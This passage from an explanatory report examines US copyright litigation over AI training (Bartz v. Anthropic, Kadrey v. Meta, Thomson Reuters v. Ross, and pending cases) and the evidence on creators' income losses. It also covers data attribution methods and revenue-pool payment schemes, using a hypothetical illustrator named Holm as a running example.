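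Anthropic had downloaded far more than the settlement covered. It had taken about 15 pirated files for every book on the settlement's list, although many were duplicates. To qualify, a book had to come from LibGen or the second pirate library, a copy of a collection called Z-Library. Alsup had refused to include books taken only from Books3, whose records were poorer. The book also needed a standard identifying number, and its owner had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Many foreign and self-published authors never register, so they got nothing. Authors whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned also got nothing.

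Registration matters because it gives access to statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving that she lost anything. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, this comes to:

| Award per book | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $360 million |
| $3,000, close to the settlement | $1.44 billion |
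| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion |

At the minimum, Anthropic would have paid about a quarter of what it agreed to pay. But the top figure was so large that even a small chance of it mattered. Suppose the company was sure to lose and could face only the minimum or the maximum. If *q* is the chance of the maximum, the expected award in billions of dollars is

0.36 × (1 − *q*) + 72 × *q*,

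which reaches 1.5 when *q* is about 1.6 percent. A real jury could have chosen any figure in between, and Anthropic might have won on appeal, but the sum helps to explain why a company would settle.

Piracy was the costly issue in this case because Alsup had already found training to be fair use, so Anthropic owed nothing for it. If the 480,000 books cost $15 each, the company could have bought them for $7.2 million and scanned them lawfully. Downloading pirated copies instead exposed it to damages of at least 50 times the price of each book.

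Anthropic did not admit liability in the settlement, and the authors had already lost on training, so the common descriptions of the settlement as payment for training, or as an admission that training was illegal, are wrong. A settlement also sets no precedent, because the parties end the dispute by contract and no judge decides the remaining questions. Alsup's ruling, made before anyone agreed to pay, is better evidence that the library was unlawful.

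None of this would help Holm much. If she never registered her drawings, she couldn't claim statutory damages, no matter how the developer obtained the drawings. She would have to prove her own loss or show what part of the developer's profits came from her work, which would be tiny among a billion images. If she had registered in time, and a court counted every drawing as a separate work, the minimum statutory award for 400 drawings would be $300,000.

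### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district. Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries and also won on training. But Chhabria's reasoning was so different that parts of the ruling read like a win for the authors who sued.

Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. He treated Meta's downloads as part of the training, whereas Alsup had judged Anthropic's library separately. The facts differed somewhat, since Anthropic had wanted a permanent library for general use. The thirteen authors made two main arguments on the fourth factor. The first was that Meta's Llama models could reproduce passages from their books, but the evidence showed that Llama would return no more than about 50 words of any of them, which is consistent with the tests on Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The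 second was that they had lost licence fees, an argument Chhabria rejected as circular.

He thought they had overlooked the best argument, market dilution. He gave the example of a model trained on biographies, which might produce an endless supply of new ones. Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably still sell, because readers want that particular book, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not.

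Suppose readers buy 1,000 gardening guides a year, 10 copies each of 100 titles. A company trains a model on these guides, and its customers use the model to publish 400 more. If readers buy no more guides than before and can't tell the titles apart, each title now sells two copies. The original writers have lost 80 percent of their sales, even though no new guide contains a sentence copied from theirs. A writer whose readers ask for her by name would lose much less.

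Chhabria criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because teaching children to write doesn't give one person the power to produce countless competing books with almost no effort. He expected that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and called the idea that this would stop the technology "ridiculous". He reasoned that the companies would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as badly as they said.

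Meta won anyway. It had submitted expert evidence that Llama had not affected the authors' sales, and the authors had almost no evidence to rebut it. Stafford, a copyright specialist at Ohio State University's library, quotes the judge's finding that they offered "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". With better evidence, they might have reached a jury or won outright. Chhabria stressed that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. In Contreras's summary, training is "usually not fair use" and Meta won because of "poor lawyering". A separate dispute over other issues was still heading for trial when he wrote.

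Critics of dilution point out that copyright has never protected an author from rivals who don't copy her. The Copyright Act refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", and they see a thousand new gardening guides as ordinary competition, however the guides were made. Sag argues that individual rights are poorly suited to speculative, collective harms. A court would also struggle to connect the harm to a particular plaintiff, since the model might have flooded the market just as badly without training on her work.

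The usual reply is that the Act also mentions the "value" of the work, and that copying one book has never before helped anyone produce thousands of competing ones. This seems a fair reason to let creators present evidence, but they still have to show that the copying, and not automation in general, reduced their sales. Sag himself accepts that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances.

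### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: a copy built to compete

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against the developer Ross Intelligence in a case that began well before ChatGPT's release. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judge's ruling, and link each one to the relevant passage.

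In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how the headnotes got into the training data. Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from rulings, marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save effort, the writers based thousands of questions on headnotes. For instance, if a headnote stated that a landlord must give notice before entering, the memo might ask whether a landlord must do so. The "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's software learned from these memos which passages answer which questions.

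The district court compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original rulings, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. The Third Circuit agreed that these headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor", in the court's words, and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

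Ross's search engine returned only passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed anyone a headnote. So a developer can lose even if its product reproduces none of the plaintiff's work. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court cared about what the model was for.

The table below compares the three sets of rulings. The Ross column gives the district court's findings on each factor, and the appeals court affirmed the overall result.

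| Factor | *Bartz*, training | *Bartz*, pirated library | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, district court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours developer | Favours authors | Favours developer | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours Ross |
| Amount copied | Favours developer | Favours authors | Favours developer | Favours Ross |
| Market effect | Favours developer | Favours authors | Favours developer, for lack of evidence | Favours Thomson Reuters |
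| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Ross lost the case even though it won two of the four fair use factors. In the district court, Judge Stephanos Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters sold any. The two California judges refused to count that kind of harm. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought Bibas was wrong to give the fourth factor, market harm, absolute priority, but conceded that his finding of market harm might not be unreasonable because Ross meant to replace Westlaw.

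Authors Alliance, the writers' group that opposes market dilution, also disagrees with the appeal ruling, arguing in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the rule that when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the words, because protecting them would amount to owning the idea. For example, there are few ways to write that a landlord must give notice before entering. The objection is serious for anyone who works with legal or technical summaries, but it matters much less to illustrators, because there are countless ways to draw a fox.

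Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens the fair use defense in generative AI cases. The court was more cautious. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that it stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Thomson Reuters had made the same point in its brief, as Hughes (2025) reports in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The company probably wanted a narrow ruling partly because it trains AI products too.

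Madigan's warning is most convincing for tools that do one job. A company that advertises an image generator to publishers as a cheap replacement for illustrators resembles Ross quite closely. A general chatbot resembles Ross less, because people also use it to fix code and write complaint letters. Ross's software also created no new expression, and the California judges called training transformative largely because Claude and Llama do create new expression.

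Mills goes further than Madigan and says the ruling means training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding relies on competition and similar purpose, and doesn't mention licensing.

### How far each ruling reaches

None of these rulings is the law of the whole United States, because a district court's decision binds only the parties. Alsup and Chhabria worked in the same district and disagreed about dilution within a week, and neither had to follow the other. Judges can also change their own minds. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* notes that Bibas largely refused to decide *Ross* without a trial in 2023, then revisited that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters in 2025.

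The Third Circuit's ruling has more force, but it binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large AI cases are in California and New York, where judges can treat *Ross* as persuasive or ignore it.

Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026), published seven months before the *Ross* appeal ruling, described an emerging consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. It also described sharp disagreement on other issues. That view still fits the evidence, as long as the consensus is limited to models that really are general-purpose.

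### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

Two government bodies have also given opinions, with different emphases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) summarises the Copyright Office's May 2025 report as concluding that some training may be fair use and some may not. The Office considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model can't reproduce parts of the works. It considered copying from pirate sources to generate competing material unlikely to be fair when the developer could reasonably have bought a licence. Many uses fall in between, as would a commercial generator trained on drawings from Holm's open website. The Office also accepted market dilution as a harm, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory".

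In 2026 the Justice Department sided with the developers in the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that training generative tools on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost, but its tool was not generative, so the loss is little guide to how persuasive the statement will be in other cases.

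Neither document is law. A judge can adopt the reasoning of either or reject both.

### Cases still waiting for a ruling

*In re OpenAI* combines suits by the *New York Times*, other publishers and authors before one judge in New York. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim 10.8 million works and were awaiting a decision on fair use in early November. If the judge found against OpenAI, and every work qualified separately for statutory damages, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Training itself could therefore be the expensive issue in this case, whereas in *Bartz* the expensive issue was piracy, only because training was ruled fair use.

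The New York judge has to follow both the Google Books decision, which helps OpenAI, and the Texaco decision, which may help the publishers if they can show a working market for licences. To counter the claim that such a market exists, Sag argues in his brief that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, don't establish a broader market, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible.

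On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 filings that support fair use, by library associations, law professors, an investor and others. Rijo notes that the company quoted no filings from the other side. It also omitted a filing from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which backed neither party. The foundation thinks that training ChatGPT was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. So even if a developer trained a chatbot lawfully, the chatbot's answers could still be unlawful when they reproduce web pages.

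In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over song lyrics. They asked the court to rule that neither the training nor the outputs were fair use for 499 songs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Judge Eumi Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026).

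Reports of the hearings show that a judge's remarks don't reliably predict a ruling. At the first, Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs. The dismissal wasn't a fair-use ruling, and Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint.

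*UMG v. Suno* may be the most useful case for musicians, because it concerns a song generator trained on songs. One of the three big record companies has settled. On 30 October, when Suno asked the court to pause a second suit over more than 60,000 recordings, the other two were still waiting for a fair-use ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). If all those recordings qualified, statutory damages could range from $45 million to $9 billion. Suno has a weaker argument than a chatbot company that its tool serves a different purpose from the works it was trained on, so *Ross* could matter more here, though it isn't binding in Massachusetts, where the case is being fought.

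Two lawsuits over image generators, *Andersen v. Stability AI* and the studios' case against Midjourney, are unresolved. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expected the parties in *Andersen* to ask for a decision during 2026.

### What a fair-use ruling settles for users and communities

If a court finds that a developer's training was fair use and the ruling survives any appeal, the developer owes the plaintiffs in that case nothing for the training, and they can't use that claim to force the tool off the market. This helps a studio that plans to rely on the tool for several years, but the ruling doesn't cover a later version trained on other data or a different developer's product.

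It also doesn't cover what the user makes. If the cover designer publishes a generated picture that copies Holm's heron, Holm can sue her even if the developer trained the model lawfully. Some developers argue that users are responsible for outputs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that users cause any lyrics that Claude returns. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a similar argument from Midjourney, which presents its platform as an instrument that creates images only at users' direction. A user who sides with the developer in these cases is therefore supporting a defence that rests partly on blaming users.

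Anyone who trains a model further has to make their own case for fair use. The designer's brother, who collected Holm's 400 drawings to sell pictures like hers, can't rely on *Bartz*. His purpose is close to hers, her drawings are creative, he copied all of them, and he wants the same customers. He could argue that copyright doesn't protect her style and that his pictures are new, but Ross lost even though its results contained none of Westlaw's headnotes. I wouldn't be surprised if a court treated him the same way.

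A ruling against a developer wouldn't make every picture produced with the tool an infringing copy, because the ruling would concern the copies the developer made during training. A lawyer who used Ross's search engine didn't infringe the headnotes by reading what it found. The practical danger for users is that the company might withdraw the tool or close. Ross closed in 2021 and, according to Brinsa, blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

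The law resolves only some of a community's objections. Fair use is by definition use without permission, so a ruling in the developer's favour can't satisfy a member who thinks the developer should have asked. It may partly satisfy a member who objects only to illegal conduct, though she would still want to know whether the developer used pirated copies. The law also doesn't require a magazine or convention to accept work made with a lawfully trained tool.

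A rule that admits "lawfully trained" tools would be hard to apply at present. Contreras's table lists no American fair-use ruling on an image generator. For text, it lists two decisions about particular companies' models, and the judge in one of them said the decision did not establish that the training was lawful.

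## Measuring whether creators lose income and how much their work contributes

The authors who sued Meta lost partly because they offered almost no evidence about sales. Such evidence is hard to collect because the value claim covers three complaints. People may stop buying a work because they can get it from the model. A creator may lose sales or commissions to new works that copy nothing of hers. Or she may lose nothing but still have contributed to a valuable product without pay, a complaint Holm could have even in a year when her income rose.

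### Lost sales of the copied work

There is little measured evidence that generators reduce sales of the works they were trained on. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert found none, although Judge Chhabria, quoted by Legal Newsline, said his own conclusion on market harm "may be in significant tension with reality".

A small effect on sales would be hard to detect. If a novel sells 40 copies one week and 33 the next by chance, it could lose two sales a week to a chatbot without anyone noticing. Still, there are good reasons to expect fiction to lose few sales this way. Llama returned no more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books, which is too little to replace reading them. The books that models reproduce at length are mostly famous ones, which readers can borrow from a library much more easily.

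### Competition from new books

Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. The figures come from *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a study by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026). They found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, that these books had fewer readers, and that buyers gained only modestly from the extra choice. Authors who were publishing before chatbots arrived kept up their output of books without AI. This is evidence against the idea that the new books have driven established authors out, but those authors could still be earning less from each book.

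Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied the earnings of a random sample of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full texts through the AI detector Pangram and matched the books to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the sample and earned 11.3 percent of the revenue in their first months. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one brought in $643,000.

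The study's most striking figures are its least reliable. The number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it began with almost no books and included more older ones over time. Since most novels sell best when they are new, average revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

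A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. That revenue fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It fell in seven of the eight among books with no detected AI text, so the drop isn't just the result of adding thousands of AI books that hardly sell. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI had spread least and revenue for books without detected AI text rose by 35 percent.

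Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly describe their comparisons as associational. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling, and a fashion for fantasy could explain the one genre that did well. Successful authors who began using AI would also have left the "no AI text" group and lowered its average. The results make it likely that dilution is happening in self-published genre fiction, but they don't show how much each author has lost to it.

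### Imitating one author

The clearest evidence that particular books matter comes from an experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions and the same 20 sample excerpts for each author. They also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books.

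The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer in style to the original author. The writers never judged their own work. For each comparison, the table gives the odds ratio, where values above 1 favour AI, and the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

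| Readers and question | Chatbots given samples | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage, which squares the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that trained writers picked the AI passage 74 percent of the time, or slightly less than three times as often as the human one. (The study gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the others follow from the same arithmetic.)

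Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work still needed to turn the raw text into a novel.

The human passages were also imitations, so readers who prefer a model's imitation of an author to a graduate student's may still prefer the author's own writing. Nobody in the experiment bought a book or read past 450 words, and readers might have chosen differently if they had known which passages were AI-generated. However, all three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

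Fine-tuning the model on the author's books won over the trained writers, but giving it samples in a prompt did not. This is better evidence of harm from training on particular works than anything in the sales figures. It mainly supports a complaint against whoever fine-tunes a model on one person's work, as the cover designer's brother did with Holm's drawings. The acquisition claim would fail against the team because it had bought the books, but the harm would be the same.

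The experiment also casts some doubt on the sales study. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the passages from ordinary chatbots as AI-written, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. The sales study used a later version, which may detect more of the fine-tuned text, but some of its books with "no AI text" could still have been written by fine-tuned models.

### Stock images and illustration

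Research on stock images has a control group, which the book studies lack. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large site that sells ready-made pictures to businesses and journalists. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept labelled AI images, and the policy took effect about six months later. For legal reasons the site kept AI images out of categories that involve brand names, so Goldberg and Lam could compare those categories with the ones that accepted AI images, before and after the change.

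The paper's estimates imply that total sales in the open categories rose by about 48 percent, while sales of images made without AI fell by about 32 percent. (The paper's introduction gives the rise as 39 percent, which is the estimate before conversion from logarithms.) The number of artists uploading images made without AI fell by about 22 percent. Buyers got more variety, and the artists who used AI shared in the growth.

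The site pays artists a third of the net price of each licence, so artists who carried on without AI lost income when sales fell. But the fall in sales overstates the loss to artists as a whole, because it includes artists who switched to AI, even if they now earn more. According to Stanford GSB, Goldberg and Lam don't think their findings justify banning AI from such markets.

The harm to artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, can be seen in what they post. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied what happened there after the October 2022 release of NovelAI, an image generator that is good at this style. They compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less exposed because NovelAI could not reliably keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. A month after the release, 22 percent of new illustrations were AI-generated,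 compared with 4 percent of new comics.

Illustrators on Pixiv who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1 percent less than if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. Among those who linked to a page where they sold subscriptions or other work, the drop was 14.3 percent. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, and uploads fell most among artists who drew characters popular with AI users. These figures don't measure income, but illustrators on Pixiv earn money by attracting viewers and selling them subscriptions, so fewer bookmarks probably mean fewer sales.

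*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses the sudden leak of an image generator as a natural experiment on a Chinese platform for commissioned art. Average prices fell, but orders rose so much that total revenue went up, and established artists kept most of it. The new orders were mainly cheap personal ones, so an illustrator who relies on expensive commercial jobs might not have gained at all. The study also dates from the first year or so of these tools, when customers had more reason to hire someone to operate them.

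### Freelance writing and design

Clients who can draft their own product descriptions with AI don't need to hire a writer. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites research by Demirci and others on a large freelancing site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding that AI could automate fell 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators arrived.

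Falls in earnings seem to have been smaller, at least early on. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a study of work histories on Upwork, another freelancing site. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the writing jobs most exposed to it had 2 percent fewer jobs per month and earned 5 percent less. Some clients who stop posting jobs may never have hired anyone through the site, so pay may fall by less than the number of posts.

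Newer figures suggest that demand has continued to shift. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), whose data run to the first half of 2026, reports that content-writing job posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast over two years as job posts overall. It suggests that people now use ChatGPT directly for blog posts and marketing copy. These figures still count advertised jobs and don't show what writers earned in 2026.

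Some freelancers have benefited from AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research in which demand rose for skilled workers whose jobs complement AI, such as machine-learning programmers, while demand for writing and translation fell. Writers who still have clients may also benefit from working faster, since in one experiment ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent.

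### Music: many uploads, few listeners

Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that AI-generated songs passed half of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer for the first time in July 2026. By October, Deezer was receiving about 90,000 of them a day, but they made up only 1 to 3 percent of listening, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree.

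The share of listening is the better guide to lost income, because streaming services generally pay by plays. If a service divides a fixed pool of money that way and AI songs get 3 percent of plays, a musician who would have earned €1,000 earns €970. This assumes that AI songs take plays from all musicians in equal proportion. Someone who records quiet piano music for sleep would probably lose more than a singer with devoted fans.

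Deezer also limits competition from AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the service has kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, so AI songs might get more plays on a service that recommends them. Listeners don't always notice AI music. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's internal data indicated that 57 percent had some.

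### Forecasts and surveys

Campaigners often quote figures like these alongside forecasts and surveys, which are different kinds of evidence. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, has published a forecast of losses up to 2028. Such a forecast depends on an assumption about how quickly AI works will replace human ones. It may help a royalty society plan, but it can't show that anybody has lost money yet.

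The University of Cambridge has surveyed novelists about AI. Novelists know what they earn, but one whose royalties fell last year can't easily tell whether the cause was AI, a dull cover or a bad year for thrillers. Opinion polls are even weaker evidence of lost income. In the Deezer survey, 69 percent of people said that fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, which is a reason to look for losses but not a measurement of them.

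### Is copying or automation to blame?

A measured loss supports the "stolen data" objection only if using creators' work without permission helped to cause it. The relevant comparison is with a market in which every generator was trained on licensed work:

loss from copying = income if all generators were licensed − actual income

Suppose Holm earned £30,000 a year before image generators and now earns £18,000. If she would earn £20,000 if only licensed generators existed, then £2,000 of her £12,000 loss comes from the copying and £10,000 from automation. But if licensed generators were so poor that most publishers still hired illustrators, she might earn £28,000, and then £10,000 of the loss would come from the copying and £2,000 from automation.

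None of the market studies measures that middle figure. Goldberg and Lam estimated the effect of letting AI images onto a site, however the generators were trained. Images from generators trained only on licensed work might have taken the same sales. The book study looked for a connection with older books by counting phrases that appear in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge copy of the web. Such phrases made up 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 top-selling books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in the top 50 without any. But the phrases include "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", and Chakrabarty and colleagues say the overlap doesn't establish copying from any particular title.

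One experiment gives some idea of what an image generator could do without artists' work. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on about nine million photographs, after filtering out nearly all the paintings and drawings, and then fine-tuned it on between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. When people compared its imitations with those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name alone, 76.2 percent preferred the photograph-trained model. It won only 31.5 percent of the time against another imitation method that used Stable Diffusion.

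Exposure to millions of artworks helps, but a model without it can still pick up a style from about 20 examples. A developer could license a large photograph collection, pay a few willing illustrators for samples, and sell something that competes with Holm for simple jobs. The experiment used paintings, though, and a picture book is harder because it needs the same fox on every page. We can also learn little from the experiment about text. In the author experiment, fine-tuning worked about equally well with small and large collections of an author's books, but the underlying model had already been trained on an enormous amount of other people's writing.

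On this evidence, automation probably accounts for most of the losses in stock images and routine illustration. Switching to a licensed generator may therefore do little to protect illustrators' incomes, although licensing would pay some creators and might have slowed the arrival of cheap generators.

Training itself may also discourage creators. Kim and colleagues cite research by Peukert and others, who found that photographers uploaded less when their pictures were used for AI training. If the photographers objected to the lack of permission, asking them might have prevented the drop. If they feared competition, a licence would have helped only as far as the fee made up for the competition.

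### Why one work's contribution is hard to measure

A creator who has lost no income may still want a share of the revenue from the model. Calculating that share requires data attribution, which means estimating how much each training item influenced a model or one of its outputs.

The obvious way to measure a work's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets, but this is expensive and fails when another work can take its place. Suppose Holm and a rival draw very similar foxes, and a model is worth $100 if it has learned from either of them or from both. Removing one artist's foxes doesn't reduce the model's value, because the other's remain. The test therefore finds that neither artist contributed anything, even though removing both artists' foxes would eliminate the full $100.

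The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging. As *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) explains, it credits each contributor with her expected marginal contribution over subsets of the others. For contributor *i*, this is

φ*ᵢ* = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v* is the value of a model trained on a given set of contributors and *S* is the set of people who joined before *i*, averaged over every possible order. If Holm joins first she adds $100, and if she joins second she adds nothing, so she gets $50. Her rival also gets $50.

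But an exact calculation requires the value of a model for every possible set of contributors, which means 1,024 models for ten contributors and more than a billion for thirty. Researchers use shortcuts, but *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) still considers the method practical only for dividing revenue among a few large data providers. It also says that researchers haven't agreed on what *v* should measure or how to convert the result into money. For example, Holm's drawings might considerably improve a model's images of foxes without bringing the developer any more customers.

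Faster methods compare how a training item and an output would each change the model's weights, and give the item a high score if the changes are similar. These scores can help researchers trace where an output came from. But *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents one such method for image generators, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

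A developer could also lower the scores of the people it has to pay. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on 20 popular books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors were owed money. They then trained it further on those 15 and made it partly forget the other five. A book that the model has already learned well changes the weights less, so it gets a lower score. Under one attribution method, the authors' share of the payments fell by 62.5 percent, although the model's writing resembled particular books more closely than before. Under another, it fell by 16.7 percent.

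The larger drop came with noticeably worse predictions of unseen passages from the authors' books. The test used a tiny model, so the percentages may not apply to commercial ones. Companies would still have the same incentive, though, and further training is so common that an auditor would struggle to prove a company had done it to save money.

*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes that a musician's contract should depend on how accurately a platform can trace its outputs to her catalogue. This seems sensible, because where tracing is poor, a flat payment at least avoids relying on inaccurate estimates of how much her work contributed.

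### Dividing a pool of money

It is much easier to set aside part of a developer's revenue and divide it equally:

payment per work = share of revenue × revenue ÷ number of works

If a company earns $1 billion a year, sets aside 10 percent for creators and splits it equally among the 5 million works it trained on, each work earns $20 a year. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the payment depends on the size of the pool and the number of works.

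| Yearly revenue | Share set aside | Works | Payment per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 5 million | $20 |
| $1 billion | 1% | 5 million | $2 |
| $10 billion | 10% | 5 million | $200 |
| $1 billion | 10% | 1 billion | $0.10 |

Holm's 400 drawings would earn her $8,000 a year in the first case and $40 in the last. At $20 a year, a book would take 155 years to earn the roughly $3,100 per title that Anthropic paid in its settlement, but that settlement was for downloading pirated copies. If the pool were based on profit, a company that makes a loss would pay nothing.

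The rule for dividing the money matters as much. If half of the $100 million pool went to the 1 percent of works that the model drew on most, those 50,000 works would earn $1,000 each and the rest about $10. Payment by length would give an 80,000-word novel 100 times as much as an 800-word picture book, even if the picture book took as long to make. Equal payment per work would give somebody who posts ten quick sketches a day far more than somebody who spends a month on one painting. Running costs also limit which payments are worth making. If identifying and paying the owner costs $5 per work each year, that uses up a quarter of a $20 payment and exceeds a $2 one.

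No formula determines how big the pool should be. A developer can do without any one of 5 million works but not all of them, so an author who bargains alone can expect almost nothing, while authors who bargain together could ask for a large part of the revenue. Whatever total they agreed on, the payments would still not match anyone's losses. An illustrator who lost £5,000 in commissions to a generator trained on a billion pictures might get $40, while a photographer who lost no work might get several times as much because they had posted more pictures.

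## Getting permission: opt-outs, licences and models trained on licensed work

A payment from a pool of revenue would bring Holm some money, but it wouldn't let her refuse training on her work. She can refuse by posting a notice on her website or agree by signing a licence. Many creators do neither, and European law has a default rule for them.

### The European exception

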